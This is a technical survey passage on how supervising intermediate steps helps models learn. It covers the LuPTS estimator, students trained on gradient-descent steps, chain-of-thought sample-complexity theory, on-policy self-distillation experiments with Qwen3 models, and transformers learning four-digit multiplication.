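The guarantee for LuPTS needs strong assumptions. Each state must depend on the past only through the state just before it, and Y only through X_T. All the links must be linear, with normally distributed noise that is equally strong in every direction. Then both estimators are unbiased, and their expected squared errors satisfy

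E‖θ̂_LuPTS − θ‖² = E‖θ̂_OLS − θ‖² − E‖θ̂_OLS − θ̂_LuPTS‖².

The last term cannot be negative, so LuPTS is never worse on average. This result is exact for a finite number of examples, whereas the theorems on generalized distillation only compare upper bounds.

A chain with one number per state shows why LuPTS can be more precise than OLS. Let x₂ = x₁ + noise and y = x₂ + noise, where x₁ and both noises have variance 1. With n examples, OLS estimates the slope from x₁ to y with a variance of about 2/n, because both noises add to the error. LuPTS estimates the slope of each link and multiplies the two. The first slope estimate has variance 1/n. The second has variance 1/(2n), because x₂ has twice the variance of x₁ and a wider spread makes a slope easier to estimate. The product has a variance of about 1.5/n, so OLS needs a third more examples for the same precision. If either link had no noise,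 the two methods would give the same estimate.

The assumptions can fail even when the overall relation is linear. If X₁ is positive, X₂ is its square, and Y is √X₂ plus noise, then Y is X₁ plus noise. OLS estimates this relation correctly, but LuPTS is biased because it fits straight lines to two curves. LuPTS also gets worse if X₁ affects Y directly as well as through the chain. In simulations by Karlsson and colleagues, it matched OLS when the direct effect was small and lost accuracy as the effect grew.

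On real data the results were mixed. With 200 training examples, LuPTS explained 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance than OLS when forecasting air pollution six hours ahead in four Chinese cities, and it made no difference in a fifth, Beijing. For forecasts 24 hours ahead it was consistently worse than OLS, probably because the errors of a biased link compound over a longer chain. It improved all the medical predictions tested, which concerned Alzheimer's disease and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. These results are better than those Provodin and colleagues found for generalized distillation, and they come mostly from small datasets, which Provodin and colleagues' new tests hardly covered.

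Karlsson and colleagues also work out what happens if LuPTS serves as the teacher in generalized distillation. The student is a linear model that sees only X₁ and trains on squared error, with λ now weighting the true outcomes and 1 − λ the teacher's predictions. The result is a weighted average:

θ̂_student = λθ̂_OLS + (1 − λ)θ̂_LuPTS.

This is because least squares is linear in its targets. Fitting the true outcomes gives θ̂_OLS, fitting the teacher's predictions gives θ̂_LuPTS, and fitting a mixture gives the same mixture of the two. When the assumptions hold, the student's expected error exceeds the teacher's by λ² times the gap between OLS and LuPTS. In the chain above, λ = ½ gives an expected error of about 1.625/n, so the student keeps three quarters of the teacher's gain over OLS, but copying the teacher outright would be better. Distillation becomes useful when the chain is misspecified,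 because the mixture can then balance the bias of LuPTS against the variance of OLS. In the 12-hour pollution forecasts, the distilled students did best.

### A predictor with no steps left in it

In the standard simulation by Karlsson and colleagues, each state has 25 numbers and there are ten time points. LuPTS estimates nine matrices and a vector, 5,650 numbers in all, and multiplies them into a vector of 25 coefficients, which is the whole predictor. The intermediate steps affect the predictor only by making these coefficients more accurate. Many different chains have the same product, so nobody could recover the nine matrices from the predictor, and it contains no estimate of X₂ that a researcher could overwrite.

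A user could apply the matrices one after another instead of multiplying them together. The predictions would be the same, but the predictor would now compute an estimate of X₂, and changing that estimate would generally change the answer. Keeping the matrices separate also changes what people can inspect. For the myeloma data, Karlsson and colleagues found that the largest weights in the LuPTS outcome model belonged to the disease stage and the projected level of a protein that doctors use to track the disease. They regard this as a more clinically intuitive explanation than the weights of the ordinary model. But the explanation refers to projected values late in the chain, so someone who multiplied the matrices together would lose it, even though the predictions would stay the same.

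### A model that has to take the steps

Takanami and Pehlevan's model learns a procedure for solving regression problems. Each task hides a vector w of D numbers. The model sees a context of L examples, each an input x and a noisy value of w·x, and has to estimate w. The training steps come from gradient descent. Starting from s₀ = 0, the teacher repeatedly improves its estimate by

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − (η/L) X(Xᵀsₖ − y),

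where the columns of X are the inputs, y holds the observed values, and η is the step size. The teacher records K steps for each of M tasks. The student is one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models. It receives the context and the current estimate sₖ, and trains to predict sₖ₊₁. At test time a program feeds each output back in as the next estimate, for as many steps as the user likes.

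Takanami and Pehlevan fix most of the parameters and leave one D-by-D matrix A to learn. The student's update is then

ŝₖ₊₁ = sₖ + (1/L) X(XᵀAsₖ + ηy),

which is exactly gradient descent if A is −η times the identity matrix. Whether training finds this matrix depends on three quantities: the context ratio α = L/D, the task ratio τ = M/D, and the budget φ = τ(K − 1). The budget contains K − 1 because the first step starts from zero, where A has no effect and the data reveal nothing about it. In the limit of large D, the learned update is gradient descent when

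φ > max(1, 1/α).

The condition amounts to having more equations than unknowns. For D = 96, the unknowns are the matrix's 9,216 entries. With α = 2, the context has 192 examples, and each useful step supplies 96 equations. At K = 2, each task has one useful step, so the student needs about 97 tasks. At K = 5, each task has four, so it needs about 25. With α = 0.625, the context has 60 examples and each useful step supplies 60 equations, so the student needs about 154 tasks at K = 2 or 39 at K = 5.

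A long solution to one problem can therefore replace short solutions to several. This substitution depends on each step producing an estimate that points in a new direction and on the teacher's steps being free of error. As gradient descent converges, its successive estimates become nearly identical, and with noisy data the later steps would be less useful. Takanami and Pehlevan therefore suggest that the diversity of the states matters more than the number of steps.

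Below the threshold, the student fits every training step perfectly with the wrong matrix. What happens when it keeps going depends on the budget and the context, with two critical budgets φ₋ and φ₊ that vary with α. For small step sizes there are four phases:

| Context ratio | Budget | Error after many steps t |
|---|---|---|
| Any | φ > max(1, 1/α) | The same as for gradient descent |
| α < 1 | φ₊ < φ < 1/α | Stays bounded |
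| α < 1 | φ₋ < φ < φ₊ | Grows exponentially |
| α < 1 | φ < φ₋ | Grows as t² |
| α > 1 | φ < 1 | Grows as t² |

### Accumulation, amplification and a dip in the middle

The t² growth comes from error accumulation. When α > 1 and the budget is too small, the student performs gradient descent only in the directions that the training states covered. In the other directions, it adds the information from the context at every step but never subtracts what it has already added.

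In a direction where the correct value is 1 and η is 0.15, each step of gradient descent multiplies the estimate by 0.85 and adds 0.15. Starting from 0, the estimate reaches 0.28 after two steps and 1 after a hundred. A student whose update doesn't depend on its current estimate in this direction adds 0.15 each time. Its estimate is 0.30 after two steps, close to gradient descent's 0.28, but 15 after a hundred. This estimate grows in proportion to t, so the squared error grows as t².

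In error amplification, the student responds to its current estimate, but in the wrong direction. If it multiplies the estimate by 1.05 before adding 0.15, it reaches 0.31 after two steps and about 390 after a hundred. Each error makes the next one larger, so errors grow exponentially. In the bounded phase, the learned update is still wrong, but the context adds nothing in the directions where errors could build up.

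These two mechanisms explain why more step data can hurt at first. With short contexts and very little data, the matrix A is close to zero and the student mostly accumulates. With somewhat more data, it learns to use its current estimate, but a context with fewer examples than dimensions constrains the rule only in some directions. The student's rule satisfies those constraints but can move the estimate the wrong way on a new context. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without duplicates, which cannot distinguish sorting from removing duplicates and then sorting. Only more data, spread over many contexts, determines the rule. For D = 96, α = 0.625 and K = 2, adding tasks takes the student from quadratic to exponential growth, then to a bounded error, and finally, at about 154 tasks, to gradient descent.

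The dip also appeared when Takanami and Pehlevan trained all the attention weights, both in linear attention and in a two-head version with the softmax that ordinary transformers use. At intermediate data budgets the error grew quickly with the number of steps, and at larger budgets the models became stable. In the softmax version the phases blurred together. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that their theory may also explain why language models fine-tuned on long written traces sometimes get worse before they get better, as Ren and colleagues reported in 2026. The parallel is loose because Ren and colleagues tracked performance during training, while the theory compares fully trained students given different amounts of data.

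### Running past the end of the training steps

The three rules in the example gave 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31 after two steps, but 1, 15 and 390 after a hundred. Running a model for more steps than its training traces contain is therefore a sensitive test of whether it has learned the rule that generated them.

The test can also expose a shortcut. A flexible network could use the current estimate only to identify which step it is on, then compute the next estimate from the context alone. It would reproduce all K training steps, but its training would not determine what it does at step K + 1. A student in the recovery phase, by contrast, continues gradient descent for however many steps it is run.

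To pass, a model has to follow the trajectory of the intended rule. Staying stable isn't enough, because students in the bounded phase stay stable with the wrong rule. A model that fails may still have a nearly correct rule, because its errors can amplify and carry it far off course.

Gradient descent also shows how intervening on a step can mislead. Suppose a researcher adds 1 to the estimate after step 2 in the example. The next estimate changes by 0.85 and the one after by 0.72. By step 100 the difference is less than a millionth, because the procedure corrects errors. Someone who looked only at the final answer might conclude that the model ignores its steps, even though every estimate depends on the one before. An interchange intervention would avoid this mistake because it compares the change in the model's answer with the change gradient descent would produce, which here is almost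 zero.

The model cannot show whether training on steps makes a network execute them, because its design guarantees that it will. The student receives no earlier estimates and produces only the next one, its parameters rule out updates that ignore the context, and a program handles the recursion. The fully trained versions keep the recursion and a mask that forces every update to depend on the context. A network like Network B, which has a separate branch for displaying the steps, therefore cannot arise. The mathematics determines which rule the student applies at each step.

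### What the statistics of written traces guarantee

A more general theory covers models that generate a trace token by token. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider an unknown function f that maps any text to its next token. Applying f to a question T times produces a trace whose last token is the answer. The learner knows a class of functions that contains f and sees either the answers alone or the whole traces. Either way, it must predict only the answer to a new question.

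If the class has VC dimension d and the tokens are binary, the number of examples needed with answers alone grows at most in proportion to d·T, and for some classes this growth is unavoidable. Joshi and colleagues reduced this to d·log T with whole traces, partly because each trace contains T separate examples of what f does next. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then removed the dependence on T for whole traces and showed that with answers alone, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur. In one of its examples, the function holds a secret string of bits and, given any opening part of the string, outputs the next bit. The answer after T steps reveals one bit of the string, while the trace reveals T bits.

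Traces can also save computing time. Joshi and colleagues examine functions that output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits passes a threshold. A learner given the traces can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. If a standard assumption about the hardness of learning certain circuits holds, no efficient method exists for learning from the answers alone. Joshi and colleagues call this computational gap perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces.

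How much a trace helps depends on what it reveals. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by asking how often a wrong candidate would escape notice. For each candidate whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions, they take the probability that its trace and answer both match the true ones. The negative logarithm of the largest such probability is the information I(ε). For a finite class H, a learner that picks any candidate consistent with the data has an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after

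(log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. With answers alone, the standard bound has ε in place of I(ε). Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and every candidate that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also has the wrong trace on at least half of all questions. For 95% confidence, the learner needs about 15 traces, compared with about 990 answers.

In simulations with small automata that read ten symbols, where the trace lists the states visited, the theory predicted a 600-fold reduction in the number of training examples needed, and the measured reductions were between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. If the steps are unrelated to the answer, I(ε) offers no improvement over answers alone. Traces can even do harm when no function in the class can reproduce the expert's steps. The class may still contain a function with perfect answers, but a learner that minimises errors on the whole trace will not necessarily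 choose it.

These guarantees cover only the answer, so errors in the steps don't count at test time. Other results cover the steps too. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves that, in the worst case, learning to reproduce the entire trace without error takes no more examples than learning to predict one token. Li's method is far too slow to run. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, match its rate for binary tokens with a practical method. They train several generators on random resamples of the data and have them vote on every token. For traces of 1,000 tokens and 95% confidence, 16 generators are enough. Because the generators may err at different steps, their votes can produce a flawless trace even when none of them would have produced it alone.

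Even a guarantee of perfect traces does not determine how a network produces them. *CoT Information* defines a candidate as a function from a question to an answer and a trace, and by design its theory does not cover how a network implements that function. Networks A and B are the same candidate, so no theorem about candidates can distinguish between them.

Joshi and colleagues' setting doesn't avoid this, even though the answer there is a function of both the question and the trace. That function can ignore the trace, and the guarantee covers only traces that the true f would produce. Those traces never contain an edited line such as "12 × 4 = 58", so the theory doesn't constrain what the learned function does after such a line.

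The threshold functions are an exception, because their input is only the last d bits. In one simulation in *CoT Information*, the window is 8 bits long and the answer is the 16th bit generated. By then the window no longer includes the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the generated bits. A transformer that can still attend to the question when it answers doesn't have this constraint.

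## Language models taught by a copy of themselves that sees the solution

With a language model, a developer can use privileged information without training a separate teacher. The model's output depends on its input, so the same network can be the teacher when the input includes a worked solution and the student when it doesn't. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced this method for mathematical reasoning in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and called it on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). They compare it to a pupil who gets a problem wrong, studies the solution and finds where the attempt failed. Several groups have since obtained much of the same improvement without the solution, so it is disputed whether the student learns the solution's steps.

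### How the method works

One of Zhao and colleagues' example problems is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, the solution (6x + 2, which gives 14), an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and the student's attempt. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the attempt it gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For an attempt of n tokens, the loss is

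(1/n) Σₜ D( p_T(x, z, hₜ) ‖ p_S(x, hₜ) ),

where x is the problem, z is the solution, hₜ is the part of the attempt before position t, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token. D measures how far apart they are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p_T log(p_T/p_S) over all tokens. If the student gives 14 a probability of 70% and 16 a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%, the divergence at that position is about 0.20. Words of style turned out to produce much larger divergences than mathematical ones, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any single token can add.

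In the generalized distillation of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a teacher trains on the privileged information alone and then gives the student one soft label per example. An OPSD teacher needs no training. It starts with the same weights as the student and differs only in its input, so the loss would start at zero if both received the same input. The student also writes the text that the teacher scores. If the student writes "12 × 4 = 58", the teacher scores the tokens that follow this mistake, although no reference solution contains it. The student therefore trains on the situations its own writing leads to, which is what "on-policy" means.

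The original setup gave the teacher a second advantage. Qwen3, the model family in most of these experiments, can either reason at length before it answers (thinking mode) or respond directly. The teacher was in thinking mode and the student responded directly, so their probabilities would have differed even if the teacher had not seen the solution. A student's improvement in this setup may come from the teacher's access to the solution, its thinking mode, or both.

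### Six versions of the same solution

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of seeing the solution from the effect of thinking mode by adding a reference-free control, in which the teacher is still in thinking mode but sees only the problem. They also prepared 5,319 mathematical problems with six views of each solution, all ending in the same answer. For 6 × (5 − 2) + 4, the view called the gist is one sentence about the order of operations, while the full trace is a long monologue that includes doubts and double-checking.

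They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 1,536 of the problems and tested it on 384 others in thinking mode. The original model already got 80.2% right.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference-free) | 0 | +1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | +1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | +2.41 |
| Gist | 76 | +2.15 |
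| Key points | 284 | +2.80 |
| Clean solution | 526 | +3.10 |
| Summary | 841 | +2.54 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | +2.38 |

The reference-free student achieved more than half of the largest gain, and the full trace did no better than the answer alone. The clean solution beat the reference-free control by 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41). But with six views tested at once, one may look good by chance. After Holm's standard correction for this, none was significantly better than the control.

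Two other differences survived correction. Replacing the clean solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered accuracy by 1.95 points, and doing the same with the key points lowered it by 2.15. The content of a solution therefore matters to some extent, although each comparison rests on a single training run. The comparisons also can't show by themselves that the right solution helps, because the wrong one might lower accuracy. On three sets of contest problems from outside the collection, no view was clearly better than the reference-free control.

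The full trace helped most clearly with another model, SmolLM3-3B. At step 50, the full-trace student scored 2.0 points higher than the reference-free student, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. By step 100, both students had fallen below the original model, the full-trace student by 2.2 points and the reference-free student by 5.3.

When the same SmolLM3 students responded directly, the ranking at step 50 was reversed. The reference-free student, whose training involved no solutions, had gained 13.2 points over the original model, while the full-trace student had gained only 2.6. The reference-free student's direct responses had grown from an average of 833 tokens to 5,760, which suggests that it had begun to reason at length in the mode meant for short answers. About a fifth of its responses gave no answer in the required form.

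### When the student writes long attempts

In all these runs, the student trained on direct attempts of at most 1,024 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues had it write long attempts in thinking mode instead, with the same problems, references and tests, training lowered scores rather than raising them. At step 50, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.2% with only the answer, 77.5% with the clean solution and 75.1% with the full trace, compared with 80.2% for the original model. With direct attempts, the three scores had been between 82.4% and 84.6%. SmolLM3 with the full trace scored 78.0% with long attempts and 84.8% with direct ones, compared with 82.2% for the original model.

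Running both models in thinking mode comes close to directly testing what the solution contributes, because the solution is then the only initial difference between them. The test isn't clean, because the loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt. The mode, the length of the attempt and the share of it that was supervised therefore all changed together.

The teacher's scores only partly explain the reversal. Given the full trace, the teacher lowered the probability of correct direct attempts less than that of incorrect ones, but it favoured incorrect long attempts over correct ones. Given only the answer, it favoured correct long attempts, yet the student still got worse. In both settings, the teacher also lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check". When Zhang and colleagues removed the loss at those words in direct training, it hardly changed how often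 the student used them and did not improve its accuracy.

They attribute the gains to OPSD giving the model better access to abilities it already has. The model uses the same weights for thinking and for answering directly, so a student that learns from a thinking teacher's scores on direct attempts may also get better at thinking. As evidence, they note that Qwen's gains were largest on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts but got right 62% of the time in thinking mode. But these problems also left the most room for improvement, which weakens the evidence.

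A check using the original OPSD training data, including the solutions, supports the explanation better. On 90 contest problems, accuracy rose by 10 points on those the original model had solved in some but not all of 12 attempts, and by less than one point on those it had never solved. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt out of 12 fell by 7.8 points, while the share whose most common answer was correct rose by 7.8. Training made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once. A student that improves after its teacher has seen the solutions may therefore not have learned the steps in them.

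### Removing or replacing the solution

Other groups reached similar conclusions with different controls. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) found that OPSD still worked when they gave the teacher a different problem with its worked solution. They kept the student's prompt, the way the student generated attempts, the frozen teacher and the loss the same.

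Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, varied both the teacher's mode and its reference, but kept the student in direct mode for training and the main tests. Qwen3-8B originally averaged 35.6% on four benchmarks. After training on mathematics with a teacher in thinking mode, it averaged 59.4% when the teacher saw the correct solution and 60.3% when the teacher saw no solution.

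With a teacher in direct mode, a control without a reference would have taught the student nothing, so some text in the teacher's input must have caused the improvement. The correct solution raised the average to 59.5%, but another problem's solution raised it to 67.6%. Shrestha and Tessier trained each student only once, so part of the gap may be chance, but another problem's solution also led to higher scores than the correct one on all three contest benchmarks for the 4B and 1.7B models. A worked example may change how the teacher writes, and the student can copy that without learning anything about the problem at hand.

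Showing the teacher the correct solution helped in some cases. With a thinking teacher, it improved the 4B model on three mathematics contests and the 1.7B model on two. But after training on science problems, the 1.7B model did better on all three science benchmarks when the teacher had not seen the solution.

Shrestha and Tessier also split the teacher's signal into two parts. If T is the teacher's probability for a token with the solution, N is its probability without it, and S is the student's probability, then

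log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

The first part comes from the solution, and the second is what a thinking teacher would supply even without seeing the solution. During training with a thinking teacher, the 8B student's predictions moved more in the direction of the second part. But directions computed from other problems matched the student's changes about as well, so the movement doesn't establish that the student was recovering the model's thinking behaviour, or what caused the gains.

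Studies disagree somewhat about how much seeing the solution changes the teacher. By Shrestha and Tessier's measure, the solution accounted for 46% of the initial difference between teacher and student on mathematics. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that it barely changed the teacher's probabilities. In one example attempt, the most likely tokens scored almost the same with and without the solution. Both findings can be true because Shrestha and Tessier's measure gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including the many thousands that neither model would ever write.

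*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) separated the two advantages more fully than the other studies. Qiu and Agarwal set the mode, thinking or direct, independently for the teacher, the student's attempts and the final test, and gave the solution to only some teachers. When all three modes matched, standard OPSD brought no lasting gains. The largest gains at 4B and 8B came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student used direct mode for both its attempts and the test. After 100 steps in that setup, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 points higher at 8B than students whose teachers also saw the solution. At 1.7B the difference was small and uncertain.

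Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage" because the student gains from the difference between two modes of the same model. The transfer was limited on problems that the original model never solved in 16 direct attempts. Repeated training brought direct accuracy on these problems to only 3% to 7%, while the same trained models solved 62% to 78% of them in thinking mode.

### Where privileged context has helped

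The best evidence for privileged information comes from tasks where the teacher sees something the student could rarely find by itself. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained agents to plan trips and to serve the customers of an online shop. The privileged information was a record of the actions that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had taken when it succeeded, without its reasoning. Their version of OPSD maximises

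expected reward − β × KL(student ‖ teacher),

so the student earns a reward for completing the task and pays a penalty for straying from the teacher's probabilities.

Qwen3-8B succeeded on 37.5% of new trips after this training, compared with 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In the shop, it succeeded 27.3% of the time after this training and 23.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Penaloza and colleagues' other method, π-Distill, also trains the teacher to use the record. It reached up to 44.1% on trips and 31.1% in the shop.

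The ordinary reinforcement learning runs also serve as a control without the record, although Penaloza and colleagues don't present them that way. Without the record, the teacher would be identical to the student and the penalty would vanish, leaving only the reward. The ten-point gain on trips therefore very probably comes from having the record. Their main comparison doesn't include a teacher given a record from the wrong task, but they did vary what the record contained. For trips, the OPSD students did best when it contained both the tools' names and their exact inputs, which suggests that the details mattered. In the shop, the same detailed record was the worst choice for the 8B model.

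These results need not conflict with those on mathematics. The original Qwen3-8B succeeded in the shop only 3.4% of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model started at 80.2% on mathematics. In the mathematics experiment too, the clean solution helped most on problems the model had never solved directly, where it added 3.1 points over reference-free training.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, also found context useful, but for their two larger models the best context left out the steps. They compared showing the teacher the full solution, averaging 657 tokens, with showing it a named strategy, a general way to frame the problem, a category of about 18 tokens, or the answer alone. Within each model size, they kept the student's prompt, the teacher's weights, the training problems and the loss the same. On three mathematics contests, the best short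 context beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 at 8B, and the answer alone came within 0.2 points of it. At 1.7B, the full solution was best, but it beat the category by only 0.3 points.

These scores take the best of eight checkpoints for each contest, so they probably overstate what a user would get. The comparison also lacks a reference-free teacher. Every teacher was in thinking mode and every student in direct mode, so the comparison shows which context is better, but not how much of the three- to eight-point gain over the original models came from having any context.

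A useful reference solution can come from the model itself. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) has the student make several attempts at a problem. The teacher is given the shortest correct attempt and scores the opening of the longest wrong one. The paper adds this method to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. With an 8B model, the combination averaged 65.6% on three contests, compared with 64.0% for GRPO alone and 64.8% for OPSD with reference solutions. With smaller models, OPSD with reference solutions scored higher overall, perhaps because a weaker model's own correct attempts are less reliable.

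Apparent gains can also come from testing on the training problems. In a related method, SDPO, the teacher sees a successful attempt and the error messages from running a program. Its developers trained and tested it on the same coding problems, with half of each problem's test cases hidden during training. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into separate training and test sets. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on the training problems but lowered it by 2.5 on the test problems, where GRPO raised it by 3.7.

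Qiu and Agarwal do report one gain on mathematics that a difference in modes cannot explain. They tested Purified OPSD, a variant by Shen and colleagues that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model. Both teacher and student were in thinking mode, so a teacher that saw only the problem would have produced no training signal. After 100 steps, the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original Qwen3 models, while standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Targets based on the solution can therefore help, but telling whether the steps mattered would require a control that uses another problem's solution.

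### From a teacher that can solve the problem to a student that can

Qiu and Agarwal also looked for where the information gets lost. The teacher can use the solution. Of the problems that the model had failed 12 times, it solved at most 3% without help and 41% to 64% when shown the solution. Showing it the solution to a different problem made almost no difference. However, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution's text.

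The teacher was much worse at finding the student's mistakes. Even with the solution in its input, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the partial attempts that contained an error. Its token scores were also a poor guide, because in most settings the divergence between teacher and student distinguished wrong attempts from correct ones hardly better than chance. A teacher can therefore continue correctly from a wrong line without giving the student scores that identify that line.

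In a last experiment, Qiu and Agarwal trained students directly on verified corrections that started from an error and ended in a correct answer. The students got better at predicting such corrections on new problems, but when they had to continue from an error themselves, they did worse than students trained with standard OPSD. Predicting a correcting step thus proved to be a different skill from carrying it out, although this was a small pilot with 25 test problems for one model and 20 for the other, and the original models already got about nine in ten right.

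None of these measurements shows which intermediate values a student computes. Zhang and colleagues built their profiles from output probabilities, as Shrestha and Tessier did their directions. Adhinarta and colleagues compared gradients, which depend on a network's internals, but only to see whether self-distillation changes the weights in a direction that would raise the reward. A more direct test would train two students on the same multiplications but give their teachers different solutions, one computing 12 × 34 as 48 + 360 and the other as 340 + 68. Interchange interventions could then show whether each student uses the partial products that its own teacher saw.

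## Supervising hidden states in arithmetic and state tracking

The clearest evidence that supervising intermediate steps can change a model's mechanism comes from small transformers on two tasks. In four-digit multiplication, a network that otherwise fails succeeds when it is trained on an intermediate value. When networks track objects as they are rearranged, they can reach correct answers by two methods, and an added training task can determine which one they learn.

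In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained three transformers to output the product of two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. All three had two layers with four attention heads each and were trained on the same problems, but the training methods differed. The first was trained on answers alone. The second started with written steps, which were gradually removed during training. The third was trained without written steps but with an auxiliary loss on one intermediate number per digit.

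### A running sum for each digit

Number the digits of both factors from the lowest up, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. Long multiplication adds up the digit products that belong in each column, plus the carry from the column before:

sₖ = the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

Here rₖ₋₁ is the carry into column k, which is zero for the lowest column. The answer's digit cₖ is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the carry rₖ is ĉₖ divided by 10 and rounded down. For 12 × 34, this gives:

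| Column k | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits 8, 0 and 4, read from the highest down, give 408.

A network that has ĉₖ can compute both the current digit and the carry. But to compute ĉₖ from the question, it needs every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k. With four-digit factors, that is one product for c₀ and ten for c₃. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency because the network must combine information from many separate positions in the input.

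### Taking the written steps away

Implicit chain of thought means training a model with written steps so that it can later answer without writing them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) did this by training an emulator to predict the hidden states of a teacher that writes its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) instead deleted the written steps a little at a time during training, which was simpler and worked better.

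The trace for 12 × 34 is "8 4 + 0 6 3", which is 48 + 360 with the lowest digits first. The model first learns to write all six tokens and then the answer. The next stage removes the 8, so the model has to go straight from the question to the 4. Each later stage removes another token from the left, until only the question and answer remain. While part of the trace is left, a model that has worked out the missing tokens in its hidden states can predict the rest more easily, which probably helps it learn to do the early steps internally.

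After t training updates, the number of removed tokens is

s(t) = ⌊Δ × t/T⌋,

where T is the number of updates in one pass through the data, Δ is the number of tokens to remove per pass, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each removal changes the loss abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics each time. They also removed extra tokens at random about 2% of the time, to prepare the model for the next stage.

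With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 99% accuracy multiplying two nine-digit numbers, compared with 0% when trained on answers alone. On grade-school word problems, the larger Mistral 7B improved from 38% to 51%, but it reached 68% when it wrote out its steps.

Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens from the trace per pass. A trace for four-digit factors has about 46 tokens, so six removals eliminated it. After 13 passes, the network got every test problem right.

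### Training two attention heads to report the sum

For the network with the auxiliary loss, Bai and colleagues attached a linear output to two of the second layer's attention heads and trained it to predict ĉₖ at the position where the network predicts cₖ. The auxiliary loss was

L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (wₕ·oₕₖ − ĉₖ)²,

where oₕₖ is the output of head h at that position and wₕ is a vector of learned weights. The factors ½ and ⅛ average over the two heads and the eight digits. If a head's prediction for the middle column of 12 × 34 is 7 instead of 10, its squared error there is 9.

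This network got 99% of products right. The network trained only on answers got about 1% right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. Training it longer did not help, and neither did enlarging it to 12 layers with eight heads each.

### What changed inside

The three networks differed only in their training, so the difference in accuracy is strong evidence that the added supervision changed the computation. Bai and colleagues used three measurements to find out how the computation changed.

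The researchers changed one digit of the question at a time and recorded how the scores of the output digits responded, a method they call logit attribution. In the network trained by step removal, each output digit responded to the question digits needed to compute it. In the answer-only network, some middle digits of the product did not respond to low digits of the question that they should depend on. Because this method changes only the input, it shows which digits affect an answer but not which intermediate values carry the effect.

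They also trained linear probes to predict ĉₖ from the second layer's hidden states. For the middle and late digits, the probes had much smaller errors on the step-removal network than on the answer-only one. Like other probe results, this evidence is correlational.

The attention patterns suggest how the step-removal network collects the products. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position. Second-layer heads later attend to the positions that hold the products needed for each output digit. Predicting c₂, for example, requires a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, among other products. First-layer heads store information about both at the position of b₂, and second-layer heads retrieve it from there. This evidence is also correlational, since attention shows where information could flow and not what the network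 does with it.

The auxiliary-loss network stored and retrieved pairs in a similar way, but one of its second-layer heads also attended to all the digits needed for cₖ at once. The step-removal network had no such head. The two forms of step-level supervision produced nearly the same accuracy through similar but not identical mechanisms.

Bai and colleagues did not change ĉₖ inside any of the networks, so they have not shown that the networks use it. Probes could not show whether the auxiliary-loss network in particular uses ĉₖ, because its training required two heads to encode it. A direct test would change the internal ĉ₁ in 12 × 34 from 10 to 13 and check whether the middle digit of the answer changes from 0 to 3.

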